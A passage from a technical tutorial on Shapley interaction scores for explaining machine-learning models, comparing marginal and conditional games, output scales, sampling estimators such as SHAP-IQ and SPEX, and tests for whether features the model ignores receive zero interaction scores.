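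In the conditional game, adding a feature also changes which rows enter the average. The output is higher among rows with X₃ = 1 because X₁ is 1 in those rows, even though the model never reads X₃. Additive models are affected as well. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, studied the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), where each feature has mean 0 and variance 1. If features 2 and 3 have correlation ρ, knowing that one of them is 1 raises the expected value of the other from 0 to ρ. With feature 1 absent, the derivative of {2, 3} is therefore

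5 − (2 + 3ρ) − (3 + 2ρ) + 0 = −5ρ

Adding feature 1 to the background does not change it. At ρ = 0.5, the pair scores −2.5 in a model that only adds its inputs. An additive model is therefore a valid test of an index in the baseline or marginal game, but in the conditional game a non-zero score may be correct.

Tree software often offers the path-dependent game as another option. At a split on an absent feature, the program follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that took each one. A feature that appears in no split is null, but an additive feature need not be a dummy. Suppose two coins agree 90% of the time and a tree computes x₁ + x₂ by splitting on x₁ first. At the input (1, 1), the values are v(∅) = 1, v(1) = 1.9, v(2) = 1.5 and v(12) = 2, so the derivative is −0.4. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) uses the marginal game but lists the path-dependent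 one as an alternative, so it is worth checking which option a program uses for tree models.

Even the term "marginal" covers two games. The analyst can draw all absent features from the same row, which preserves the correlations among them, or draw each from its own distribution. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) calls the first version "marginal" and the second "joint-marginal". Features that the model ignores are null in both versions, but the features it uses can get different scores. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with the model x₁·x₂, two coins that always agree, and the input (1, 1). The average output for the empty set is 1/2 with joint draws and 1/4 with separate draws, so the pair's interaction is also 1/2 with joint draws and 1/4 with separate draws. In the conditional game the interaction is −1/2, so the choice of game can reverse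 an interaction's sign even when the model uses both features.

### The case for following the model's function

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the marginal game on causal grounds. A model is a program whose inputs cause its output. They distinguish the true properties of an object from the numbers that someone enters into the program. If we set some of these numbers by hand, the others keep their usual joint distribution, because no input to the program affects another. The average output after such an intervention equals the value in the marginal game. We don't need to know how the properties affect one another in the world to use this argument.

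Lundberg and Lee, who introduced the SHAP software in 2017, proposed the conditional game and used the marginal one as an approximation that is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues instead think the marginal game is the right one, and that attempts to improve SHAP by estimating conditional averages more accurately make it worse.

One example is the model f = x₁ with two binary features, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal. At the input (1, 1), the conditional game gives x₂ a Shapley value of 1/4 even though the model ignores it, and the pair's derivative, which measures their interaction, is −1/2. At (0, 0), these values become −1/4 and +1/2. The features are equally redundant at both inputs, so a positive interaction in a conditional game doesn't rule out redundancy.

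*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) varies the example by letting the two features agree with probability p. At (1, 1), the pair's derivative is 1/2 − p, which is zero when the features are independent (p = 1/2) and −0.4 when they agree 90% of the time. The problem therefore isn't limited to exact copies.

The conditional game is also hard to estimate. With continuous data, often no other row matches the input exactly on even one feature. Sundararajan and Najmi show that every non-empty set then has value f(x), so all features get equal Shapley values whatever the model does. The pair scores are just as uninformative. If the prediction is d above the average and there are n features, each pair's derivative is −d for the empty background and 0 for all others, so the Shapley interaction index gives every pair −d/(n−1).

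Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients with ten features. They fitted it with the Lasso, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and the final model used only three features. The conditional game still gave non-zero scores to the seven features the model ignored. For a patient whose values are all unique and whose prediction is 90 above the average, each of the 45 feature pairs would score −10. The analyst can count nearby rows as matches, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that the scores then depend on how close a row must be to count.

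Chen and colleagues compared the two games by training a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, ranking each applicant's features by Shapley value in each game, and setting up to ten features to their averages in that order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal game's rankings. This was close to certain in advance because, in a linear model, setting a feature to its average changes the log-odds by exactly its Shapley value in the marginal game, with the opposite sign. The experiment still shows how much an applicant could lose by following the other game's ranking, since changing a feature the model doesn't use has no effect on its decision.

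### The case for following the information

The marginal game runs the model on inputs that may be impossible. This is harmless in the copied-feature example because the model ignores x₃. Suppose we add a term to the model that equals 10 when x₁ and x₃ differ and 0 otherwise. The two are always equal in the data, so the new model gives the same output as the old one for every input that can occur. But in the marginal game, features 1 and 3 differ in half of the draws when exactly one of them is present. The derivative of {1, 3} therefore becomes 0 − 5 − 5 + 0 = −10 in the marginal game, while the conditional game does not change.

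If someone could enter inconsistent values, by mistake or on purpose, the −10 is a useful warning. If nobody can, it describes behaviour that will never occur, and it is forty times the size of the 1/4 interaction that does affect the predictions. The model was also not trained on such inputs, so its output for them may be arbitrary.

A related objection is that the data may not determine which function the model computes. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, use copied features to show that two formulas can agree on all possible data while depending on different features. In the running example, three models give the same output whenever x₃ = x₁, but they have different interactions in the marginal game:

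| Model | {1, 2} | {2, 3} | {1, 3} |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁·x₂ | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃·x₂ | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| x₂·(x₁ + x₃)/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |

The conditional game gives all three models 1/8, 1/8 and −3/8. Someone who wants to learn about the world from the model may prefer this result, since a detail of the training method can determine which of the three formulas is chosen. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) mainly uses conditional games. It cites the view that conditional games measure dependence on the information in a feature, while marginal games measure dependence on the feature as a term in the formula.

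For this reason, Chen and colleagues doubt that an axiom about ignored features is useful in general. In their example from biological discovery, they took gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. When they explained a Lasso model, the conditional game identified more of the 40 genes, because the Lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and the conditional game gives some credit to the rest.

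They then got similar results in less time by using the marginal game and replacing the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting that model took seconds, while estimating the conditional averages took six hours. So a researcher can give credit to correlated genes by choosing a different model, and still keep features the model ignores null.

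The gene experiment also concerns single features. It is weaker support for conditional interaction scores, because the simulated genes have only additive effects and a correct search for joint effects should find none. Correlated genes in an additive model would still have non-zero interactions in the conditional game, as the −5ρ above shows. A biologist could use those scores to find redundant measurements, but not to conclude that two genes act together.

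### What the choice depends on

In a fairness audit, the choice depends on the auditor's question. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that if a model correctly ignores a protected attribute such as sex, a conditional score could lead an auditor to believe that the model uses it. Chen and colleagues see an advantage in the same behaviour, because a model can rely on a protected attribute indirectly through features that correlate with it. They trained a model of five-year mortality on health survey data without body mass index, and the conditional game still gave that feature credit because it correlates with features in the model. The marginal game suits an auditor who asks whether the model uses an attribute directly. To find out whether predictions vary with the attribute, the auditor needs the conditional game or, as Chen and colleagues note, a simple analysis of correlations.

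A third approach uses causal relations in the world. If a loan applicant's income rises, other inputs to the model may change with it. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) accounts for such effects and splits each feature's total effect into a direct and an indirect part. In the copied-feature example, the resulting game depends on which copy causes the other. If X₁ causes X₃, setting X₃ by hand leaves X₁ unchanged, and all eight values match the marginal game. If X₃ causes X₁, setting X₃ to 1 makes X₁ equal to 1, and the values match the conditional game. So "interventional" can mean intervening on the program's inputs or on the world, and only the first guarantees that an ignored feature is null.

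*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* proposes a compromise that restricts the interventional average to plausible inputs. This avoids running the model on impossible data, but features the model ignores do not always stay null. When features 1 and 3 are copies, fixing x₃ = 1 leaves x₁ = 1 as the only plausible value, so feature 3 would again affect the average.

Recent work puts more emphasis on stating the question than on declaring one game correct. Raskutti and colleagues treat irrelevance to a function, to a statistical prediction and to a causal outcome as separate claims. Feature 3 in the example is irrelevant to the function and adds no information once we know the other two features, but it isn't null in the conditional game because it adds information to sets that lack its copy. *MinShap* (2026) makes the same point about Shapley values for predictive information,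 which can give a redundant feature a positive score. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions and propose that studies report the game they used.

There is little evidence that either game leads to better decisions. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight ways of representing absent features in a study with 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, and 3,735 case reviews. None reliably improved accuracy. Compared with no explanation, explanations from the conditional game raised the odds of higher reported confidence by 58%, while the odds of a correct decision stayed about the same. Analysts found the version with separate draws the clearest. The study used scores for single features, so it is only indirect evidence about interactions. Still, it is a reason not to treat a user's confidence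 as a sign that the right game was chosen.

The marginal and conditional games agree when all features are independent, so Chen and colleagues suggest rewriting a model in terms of independent underlying factors. For copied features, treating the copies as one player is enough. In the running example, merging features 1 and 3 gives the values 1/4 for no players, 1/2 for either player alone and 1 for both. These values are the same in both games, and the interaction is 1/4 in each. Grouping also works for dependent features that are not exact copies, if the groups are independent of one another. Features within a group then no longer get separate scores, but the data may not have supported that distinction anyway.

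### Features equal to their baseline

In the baseline and marginal games, a feature that the model ignores never has a nonzero interaction, but the interactions of a feature that the model uses can also be zero. If a feature's value equals its reference value, swapping the two changes nothing, so the feature is null in the baseline game.

Suppose we explain x₁·x₂ at (1, 1, 1) with the reference input (0, 1, 0). Feature 2 is then 1 whether it is present or absent. The values are v(∅) = 0, v(1) = 1, v(2) = 0 and v(12) = 1, so {1, 2} scores zero and feature 1 gets the full change of 1. The model is a pure product, but the scores look like those of a model that uses only x₁. Similarly, black pixels score zero when the reference input is a black image, and the number of previous defaults scores zero for an applicant with none when its reference value is zero.

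Analysts sometimes want a reference input that gives a feature no credit. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that an explanation for a rejected loan applicant could use a reference with the applicant's own age, so that age gets no credit and the scores cover only what the applicant can change. But age then scores zero because of the chosen reference, and a reader who doesn't know this might conclude that the lender's model ignores age.

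The marginal game reduces the problem by averaging over many reference inputs. In the running example, four combinations are equally likely: (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). The interaction of {1, 2} is 1 for the first reference and 0 for the other three, where at least one of the two features equals its reference value. The average of these four values is the 1/4 in the table.

Features at common values still get small interaction scores. If X₂ were 1 in 99% of rows instead of half, the score of {1, 2} would be (1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.99) = 0.005. In a linear model, a feature exactly at its average has no effect in the marginal game. Janzing and colleagues accept this because they want to explain why a prediction differs from the average, and a feature at its average doesn't help to explain that. But someone who wants to know which features the model combines can miss an interaction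 this way. Repeating the calculation with other inputs or reference values can reveal it.

### The scale of the output

The analyst also has to choose which output of the model to explain. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) points out that a logistic model has three: the log-odds or logit, which can be any number, the probability, and the final yes-or-no decision. Suppose the logit is 0 with no features present, and each of two features adds 2 to it:

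| Output | Neither | One | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.28 |
| Decision: yes if the probability is above 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Decision: yes if the probability is above 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both features are dummies on the logit scale but not on the probability scale, where the second feature has less room to raise the probability because it cannot exceed 1. If the logit started at −4, the probabilities with neither, one and both features present would be 0.02, 0.12 and 0.50, and the interaction would be +0.28. If it started at −2, the interaction would be exactly zero. The sign of the interaction therefore depends on the starting logit, even though the features always add the same amounts to it.

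A null feature remains null when we rescale a game, because if v(S∪i) = v(S), applying the same function to both values gives equal results. A dummy with a non-zero contribution is guaranteed to remain a dummy only if the rescaling is linear, meaning that it multiplies the output by a constant and may add another. If we treat the values in the three-feature example as logits and convert them to probabilities, feature 3 raises the probability by 23 percentage points when it joins the empty set, but by less than 0.01 points when it joins {1, 2}.

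In the marginal game, whether a feature is null can depend on whether we rescale the model's outputs before or after averaging them. Suppose a model's logit is 1 + x₁, where X₁ is −2, 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the input has x₁ = 0. The average logit is 1 with or without feature 1, so the feature is null. If we convert each output to a probability before averaging, the value is 0.73 with feature 1 present and 0.65 with it absent, so it is no longer null. A feature that the model ignores is null in either order, but feature 1 was null only because its effects on the logit averaged out.

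Neither scale is correct for all purposes. Sarpong and Commey define their model output as a logit when there are several classes, which suits someone who wants to know how the model combines evidence. A doctor who needs to know whether two risk factors together raise a patient's risk by more than the sum of their separate effects would want probabilities. The same issue arises with prices. If each of two features raises a house's price by half, a house worth 100 becomes worth 150 with one feature and 225 with both, so the interaction is 25 when measured in price and zero when measured in the logarithm of price.

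With several classes, the probability of a class depends on the other classes' logits as well as its own, so it is not a rescaling of its own logit. Suppose classes A and B both start with a logit of 0, and feature 3 adds 2 to the logit of B only. Feature 3 is null for the logit of A, but it lowers the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.12. A feature with zero interactions in a class's logit may therefore have nonzero interactions in that class's probability.

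## Testing the scores a program returns

An index can satisfy the dummy axiom even when the program that computes it returns non-zero interactions for a dummy. The exact formula requires the model's output for every set of features, which often takes too much computation, so most programs run the model on a sample of sets and estimate the scores. Whether a dummy still gets zero depends on how the program combines the sampled outputs.

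### Averaging sampled derivatives

The simplest approach is to pick backgrounds at random, compute the discrete derivative at each one and average the results. If the model is deterministic and feature i is a dummy, every derivative of {i, j} is zero, so the average is zero for any number of draws, apart from rounding errors.

*SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) describes an estimator of this kind for the Shapley interaction index. It puts the features in a random order and, for each pair of neighbours, uses the features before them as the background. With 14 features, one order requires 52 model calls and updates only 13 of the 91 pairs.

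Larger sets of features appear side by side in an order much less often. Going by the call counts in the paper's pseudocode, 16,384 model calls are enough for 46 orders when the program scores all sets of up to four features out of 14. A given set of four then has about a 60% chance of never appearing side by side, which leaves its score undefined. If the program prints an undefined score as zero, the set looks as if it contains a dummy, so it is worth checking how many derivatives went into a zero.

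In the marginal game, whether the program returns exact zeros also depends on how it draws the replacement values. If it uses the same data rows for all four terms of a derivative, the contribution of an additive feature cancels. If it draws new rows for each term, chance differences between the four averages leave the derivative only approximately zero.

### Weighting single evaluations

SHAP-IQ, the estimator that Fumagalli and colleagues propose, multiplies out the formula for the index instead of computing derivatives one at a time. Each score becomes a weighted sum of single outputs v(T), so one model call can update the scores of all sets at once. The program evaluates the smallest and largest sets exactly, draws the others at random and divides each drawn term by the probability of drawing it.

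Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the estimate equals the true score on average and approaches it as the sample grows. But a dummy's score is zero only because positive and negative terms cancel, and a sample may contain some terms without the ones that cancel them.

The three-feature example shows the size of the problem. The Shapley interaction score of {1, 3} is half the sum of its two derivatives:

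½[v(13) − v(1) − v(3) + v(∅)] + ½[v(123) − v(12) − v(23) + v(2)] = 0

Suppose a program evaluates the empty and full sets, which contribute 0 and 5, and then draws one of the other six sets at random. It multiplies that set's term by 6, because the set has to stand for all six. The estimates for {1, 3} are:

| Set drawn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 13 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output v | 2 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
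| Estimate | −1 | 14 | 2 | −22 | 14 | −7 |

The six estimates average to zero, as they should, but none is zero. Their standard deviation is about 12.4, so the average of 100 draws would typically be off by about 1.2. In such a small game, a program would evaluate all eight sets and get exactly zero, but it can't evaluate every set when there are 30 features.

SHAP-IQ also returns the sample variance of the drawn terms for each score. Dividing this variance by the number of draws and taking the square root gives the score's standard error, which a reader can use to judge whether a small score differs from zero.

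Fumagalli and colleagues also tried omitting the random part and using only the smallest and largest sets. This worked surprisingly well in their tests, but it can leave a dummy with a systematic error. In the example, only the full set's contribution of 5 would remain. Running the program again would give the same 5, so agreement between runs would not reveal the error.

The program should first subtract v(∅) from every output. A constant added to every output cancels in the complete sum but may not cancel in a sample. Fumagalli and colleagues warn that the variance would otherwise grow with the square of v(∅).

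### Regression on sampled sets

*Faith-Shap* defines its index as the best weighted fit to the game, so a program can estimate the scores by evaluating the game on a sample of sets and fitting the scores to those values. A dummy gets zero when the sample includes every set with the right weights, but in a smaller sample it can pick up effects that belong to other features.

Take four features and a game that equals 1 when features 1, 2 and 3 are all present and 0 otherwise. Feature 4 is null. A fit at order 2 has 11 unknowns, namely a constant, four scores for single features and six for pairs. Suppose the program has evaluated 11 sets:

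- the empty set
- the four single features
- every pair except {1, 4}
- the full set

The full set has an output of 1, and all the other outputs are 0. Matching the zeros requires the constant, the four single scores and five of the pair scores to be 0. Matching the full set then requires {1, 4} to have a score of 1. When all sixteen sets are used, Faith-Shap gives this pair a score of 0.

The error comes from the synergy of {1, 2, 3}, which a regression with only single features and pairs cannot represent. Features 1 and 4 appear together only in the full set, so the regression can't distinguish their joint effect from that synergy. If no synergy involved more features than the order of explanation, any sample that determines all the scores would give a dummy scores of exactly zero, again assuming a deterministic model.

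Repeating the fit at a higher order can show whether a suspicious score comes from omitted synergies, but it needs more data. With 20 features, raising the order from 2 to 3 increases the number of unknowns from 211 to 1,351. Some programs compensate by penalizing large scores. If they use the Lasso, a score of zero may come from the penalty rather than the game.

### Average accuracy and accuracy for dummies

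Fumagalli and colleagues compared these estimators on three kinds of game: 50 short film reviews with a DistilBERT sentiment model, 50 photographs with the image classifier ResNet18, and 50 synthetic games. The reviews and photographs had 14 features each, so exact scores could be computed from all 16,384 subsets. Each synthetic game had 30 features and was a sum of 50 unanimity games with random weights. Each method could use up to 16,384 model calls.

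SHAP-IQ had lower errors than averaging sampled derivatives, for both the Shapley interaction index and Shapley–Taylor. For Faith-Shap, regression was more accurate than SHAP-IQ on the language model but less accurate on the synthetic games. This may be because the synthetic games contain very large synergies, which a fit on pairs has to leave out. Fumagalli and colleagues plot the errors as curves and give no table of values, so the size of a typical error is hard to tell.

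These results do not show which estimator handles dummies best. The main measure was the mean squared error over all sets of a given size, which combines sets with and without dummies. The synthetic games almost certainly had no dummies, because each of their 50 random sets contains a given feature about half the time. Averaging sampled derivatives gives dummies scores of exactly zero even when its other scores are poor. For Shapley–Taylor scores of triples, one random order takes 2,912 model calls, so the whole budget allows only five orders.

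A correct total doesn't show that the zeros are correct either. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that SHAP-IQ's estimates for Shapley–Taylor always add up to v(N) − v(∅), as long as the program evaluates the small and large sets exactly, but a dummy can still get a non-zero score if errors in other scores offset it.

The shapiq library offers several of these estimators. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025) used it in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* to run permutation sampling, SHAP-IQ, a stratified method called SVARM-IQ and two versions of a regression method. If a report names only the library, readers therefore can't tell whether a dummy's interaction scores should be exactly zero.

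### Sparse estimators for long inputs

A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs, and evaluating each one separately would take too much computation. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) instead assume that only a few interactions matter. They write the game as a Fourier transform, a sum with one term for each set of features. A term keeps its size but changes sign whenever a feature in its set is added to or removed from the input. A dummy appears in no term except possibly the one for the set containing only that dummy.

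SPEX chooses which words to mask so that it can use an error-correcting code, of the kind used to repair damaged messages, to identify the sets with large terms. It treats all other terms as zero. On film reviews of 256 to 511 words, it kept about 100 terms on average and explained 76% of the variation in the model's output under random masking. The best single-feature methods explained 62%. SPEX needed 35,000 to 39,000 model calls per review.

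If no retained term contains a dummy together with another feature, all the dummy's interactions are exactly zero, but so are those of many words with small real interactions. For reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words, SPEX kept 82 terms on average. Even if each term contained five words and no two terms shared a word, they would cover only 410 words, so more than 600 would score zero on everything. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail when the interactions are not sparse.

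SPEX can also make the opposite mistake and keep a false term that contains a dummy. The quality of the fit limits the term's size, because the squared errors of all terms add up to the reconstruction's mean squared error. If the reconstruction explains 76% of the variance, a single false term could be as large as √0.24 ≈ 0.49 standard deviations of the output. The Banzhaf interaction of a pair is four times its term, so a pair containing a dummy could score almost two standard deviations. This is the worst case, since errors will usually be spread over many terms, but a good overall fit does not guarantee small scores for dummies.

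Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of model calls about tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They found that large interactions in language models usually come with large interactions among their subsets. Decision trees learn such patterns well, so the method masks words at random, fits an ensemble of trees to the outputs and computes the Fourier terms from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

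A feature that no tree splits on gets a score of zero for every interaction. However, a tree can split on a dummy if the masks that include it happen to give higher outputs. If that split comes below a split on another feature, the ensemble can contain an interaction between the two. Dropping small terms removes many of these errors, but it also removes any real interactions of the same size.

### Zeros that follow from the model's structure

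For some models, the analyst can prove in advance which features cannot interact. Muschalik and colleagues do this for graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules by passing information between neighbouring atoms. With ℓ layers, an atom's final description depends only on atoms at most ℓ bonds away. The features are the atoms, and an absent atom gets the average values of the atoms in its graph.

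If the network then combines the descriptions of all atoms linearly, its output is a sum of games, one for each atom. Atoms outside the range of a given atom are null in its game. By the linearity argument used earlier for groups of features, a set of atoms can have a non-zero synergy only if it lies within the range of some atom. In a chain A–B–C–D with one layer, A and C may interact because both are in B's range, but A and D can't because no atom has both in its range.

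GraphSHAP-IQ, the algorithm of Muschalik and colleagues, skips all the synergies that must be zero and computes the rest exactly. For a molecule of 30 atoms, it needed 7,693 model calls instead of more than a billion. The reduction is smaller for models with more layers, because each layer widens every atom's range. On a data set of molecules tested for mutagenicity, the typical reduction fell from a factor of about 100,000 with one layer to about 100 with three.

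They also gave the known zeros to existing sampling methods, which greatly improved the estimates of every method except permutation sampling. This fits the argument about averaging derivatives. If a set and all its supersets have zero synergy, every derivative of the set is zero, so permutation sampling already returned zero for these sets.

The zeros depend on the linear final step. When Muschalik and colleagues replaced it with a small neural network, accuracy was similar but atoms outside each other's range interacted. Converting the output to a probability is also non-linear, so they explain the logit instead. Before a program uses structural zeros to save time, the analyst has to check that they hold for the model and the output scale, because the program will report those zeros without computing them.

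### Noise in the model's output

So far the model has always returned the same output for the same input. But outputs can vary when a language model samples its answers or when a game estimates an average from random data rows. Suppose each evaluation has an independent error with variance σ². A derivative of a set of s features adds or subtracts 2^s evaluations, so its error has variance 2^s·σ².

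For a pair and σ = 0.05, the variance is 4 × 0.0025 = 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.10. Averaging 100 independent derivatives reduces the standard deviation to 0.01. Larger sets need many more model calls for the same precision:

| Set size | Standard deviation of one derivative | Derivatives needed for 0.01 | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 100 | 400 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 200 | 1,600 |
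| 4 | 0.20 | 400 | 6,400 |

These figures assume that the program re-evaluates each set every time it draws that set. Many programs instead store each output and reuse it, which saves time, but an error in a stored output doesn't average out over repeated draws.

A program's scores are noisy even if it evaluates every set once, and the amount of noise depends on the index. With ten features and σ = 0.05, the standard deviation of each pair's score is 0.006 for the Banzhaf interaction index and 0.017 for the Shapley interaction index. The Shapley interaction index is noisier because it gives a ninth of the total weight to the empty background and another ninth to the background with all eight other features. Evaluating the sets in the derivatives at those two backgrounds several times reduces the noise with few extra evaluations.

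Another option is to remove the randomness that comes from sampling answers. For question-answering tasks, Kang and colleagues measure how likely the model is to produce its original answer given each masked text, rather than generating a new answer each time.

### Adding a feature with known scores

An analyst rarely knows the correct scores for a model's real features, but can add a feature whose correct scores are known. The test below uses such a feature to check the index and the estimator together, with the same settings as the real analysis.

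1. **Add an input that the model cannot use.** Write a function that accepts one extra input, discards it and passes the rest to the model. Adding a word to a text would not work, because it could shift the positions of other words or change how the model reads them. In a conditional game, the new input must also be independent of the others.
2. **Run the program several times with different random seeds.** For each set that contains the new input, compute the average score and its standard error across runs. The program must not reuse stored outputs between runs if the model is noisy.
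3. **Compare the averages with zero.** An average of sampled derivatives should be exactly zero for a deterministic model. For other estimators, the averages should be within sampling error of zero.
4. **Repeat with a known additive effect.** Let the function return the model's output plus c when the new input is present. The new input should now score c by itself, and every larger set that contains it should still score zero.

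For example, suppose the score for the new input paired with feature 1 averages 0.004 over 20 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs. The standard error is 0.02/√20, or about 0.0045, so the score is consistent with zero. With 20 original features, the new input belongs to 20 pairs, and about one of them will score more than two standard errors from zero by chance. A single such score is not a failure, but it probably is if the same pair scores that far from zero again in a fresh set of runs.

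Sampling error doesn't explain a non-zero score that is the same in every run or doesn't shrink as the sample grows. The program may be leaving out part of the formula, or the regression may be omitting higher-order effects.

The additive version can find errors that the first version misses. For example, the index that multiplies the Shapley values of a set's members passes step 3 but fails step 4. The function must add c on the scale that the program explains, whether that is the logit or the probability.

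A program that returned zero for every pair would pass both versions. A test can catch such a program by adding two inputs that raise the output by c only when both are present. At order 2, the indices in the earlier table of weights should give this pair a score of c. If c is close to the smallest interaction of interest, the test also shows whether the program can detect interactions of that size, which is especially useful for methods that drop small terms.

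### Whether the other scores stay the same

Adding an input that the model ignores should arguably leave the scores of the original features unchanged. Game theorists call this condition null player out, and it is Kępczyński and Skibski's condition on removing null players. The dummy axiom does not imply it, because the axiom restricts the scores of sets that contain the new input and null player out concerns all the other sets.

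An index could give single features their Shapley values but score each pair by the sum of its derivatives over all backgrounds, instead of the average. This index is linear and symmetric, and it gives zero to every pair that contains a dummy. In the three-feature example, {1, 2} has a derivative of 4 at each of two backgrounds, so it scores 8. Adding a null feature 4 doubles the number of backgrounds and raises the score to 16. Someone comparing two models with different numbers of unused inputs would therefore see differences in interaction that come only from how many unused inputs each model has.

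The common indices don't have this problem. Kang and colleagues list formulas for the Shapley, Banzhaf, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap interactions in terms of synergies, and none of the weights depend on the total number of features. Adding a null feature leaves the existing synergies unchanged, and all the new synergies are zero, so the scores of the original sets stay the same. Readers may have to check this themselves for other indices. *Faith-Shap* compares five indices on eight properties, but doesn't include null player out.

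One can test a program for this property by running it with and without the ignored input and comparing the scores of the original sets. Adding the input changes which sets the program samples, so the comparison again needs averages over several runs. If the two averages have equal and independent standard errors, the standard error of their difference is √2 times that of either average.

If the index is linear and satisfies the dummy axiom, the additive input should not change the other scores either. If those scores stay the same with the ignored input but change with the additive one, the program may be rescaling its scores, for instance so that they add up to 1. The extra c then makes up part of the total, so every other score is smaller, although the model combines the original features as before.

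## Interpreting zero and non-zero scores

A dummy must get zero interactions, but other features can get them too, even when every score is exact. Most interaction scores are averages, which can be zero because positive and negative values cancel.

### A zero from cancellation

Take three features with the synergies m(1) = m(2) = m(3) = 1, m(12) = m(13) = −1, m(23) = 0 and m(123) = 2. Adding up the synergies inside each set gives the game:

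| Features present | ∅ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 13 | 23 | 123 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Feature 1 adds 1 to the empty set, 0 to {2}, 0 to {3} and 1 to {2, 3}. So it adds 1 when features 2 and 3 are both absent or both present, and nothing when only one of them is there. It is not a dummy. The discrete derivatives of the pairs are:

- {1, 2}: 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 without feature 3, and 3 − 1 − 2 + 1 = 1 with it
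- {1, 3}: −1 without feature 2 and 1 with it, by the same sums
- {2, 3}: 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 without feature 1, and 3 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 2 with it

An index turns the two derivatives of each pair into one score. With three features, the indices differ only in how much weight they put on the derivative without the third feature and how much on the derivative with it:

| Index | Weight without, with | {1, 2} | {1, 3} | {2, 3} |
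|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley–Taylor, order 2 | 2/3, 1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| Chaining interaction | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| Synergy | 1, 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| External interaction | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Three well-known indices give feature 1 zero interaction with both other features. With three features, these indices use the same weights, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

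The numbers in this game are chosen so that the derivatives cancel, but simple rules can also make them cancel. Suppose a fraud model outputs 1 when at least three of ten warning signs are present, and 0 otherwise. A pair's derivative is 1 when exactly one other sign is present, −1 when exactly two others are, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley interaction index gives each background size the same total weight, so all 45 pairs score zero. Each sign has a Shapley value of 0.1. Someone who sees only these scores would think that the model adds up ten separate effects, although no sign changes the output by itself.

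Dhamdhere and colleagues found these zeros in majority votes, and the same argument works for any threshold from two features to all but one. Other indices give non-zero scores in the fraud example, but the signs differ. Each pair scores about −0.08 with the Banzhaf interaction index, −0.03 with order-2 Faith-Shap and +0.02 with order-2 Shapley–Taylor.

### No simultaneous interaction on average

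According to Fujimoto and colleagues, a zero from an index that averages derivatives means that the members of the set have no simultaneous interaction on average, though they may still have other interactions on average.

For triples and larger sets, "simultaneous" needs the same caution as it does for a single derivative, because smaller groups inside the set may still interact. A pair contains no smaller group that could interact, so for pairs only "on average" needs care. In the game above, {1, 2} has an interaction against each of the two backgrounds, but these interactions average to zero.

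A zero score for a pair can rule out interaction if positive and negative effects can't cancel. If a game has no negative synergies, no discrete derivative of a pair is negative, so an average of these derivatives with positive weights is zero only if they are all zero. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices give every background a positive weight, so in such a game a zero score for a pair means that the two features never interact. The same is true if no derivative of the pair is positive. A zero from the external index also rules out interaction when no synergy is negative, because the index scores a pair by the unweighted sum of the synergies of all sets that contain it. A zero from the synergy index doesn't rule out interaction even in these cases, because that index uses only the empty background.

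### When zeros do identify a dummy

Suppose an index in Fujimoto and colleagues' class has weights that are probabilities and depend only on set sizes, and we have its scores for sets of every size. If every set of two or more features that contains feature i scores zero, then i is a dummy.

The proof relies on their formula for the score of S in terms of synergies:

I(S) = m(S) + a weighted sum of m(T) over all sets T that are larger than S and contain it

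m(S) itself has weight 1 because it appears once in every derivative of S and the weights of the derivatives add up to 1. We can now work down from the largest set.

1. No set is larger than N, so I(N) = m(N). If N scores zero, m(N) = 0.
2. Take a set S that contains i and all but one of the features. The only larger set is N, whose synergy is zero, so I(S) = m(S). If S scores zero, m(S) = 0.
3. Continue with smaller sets that contain i. Every larger set around S also contains i, so its synergy is already known to be zero, and again I(S) = m(S) = 0.

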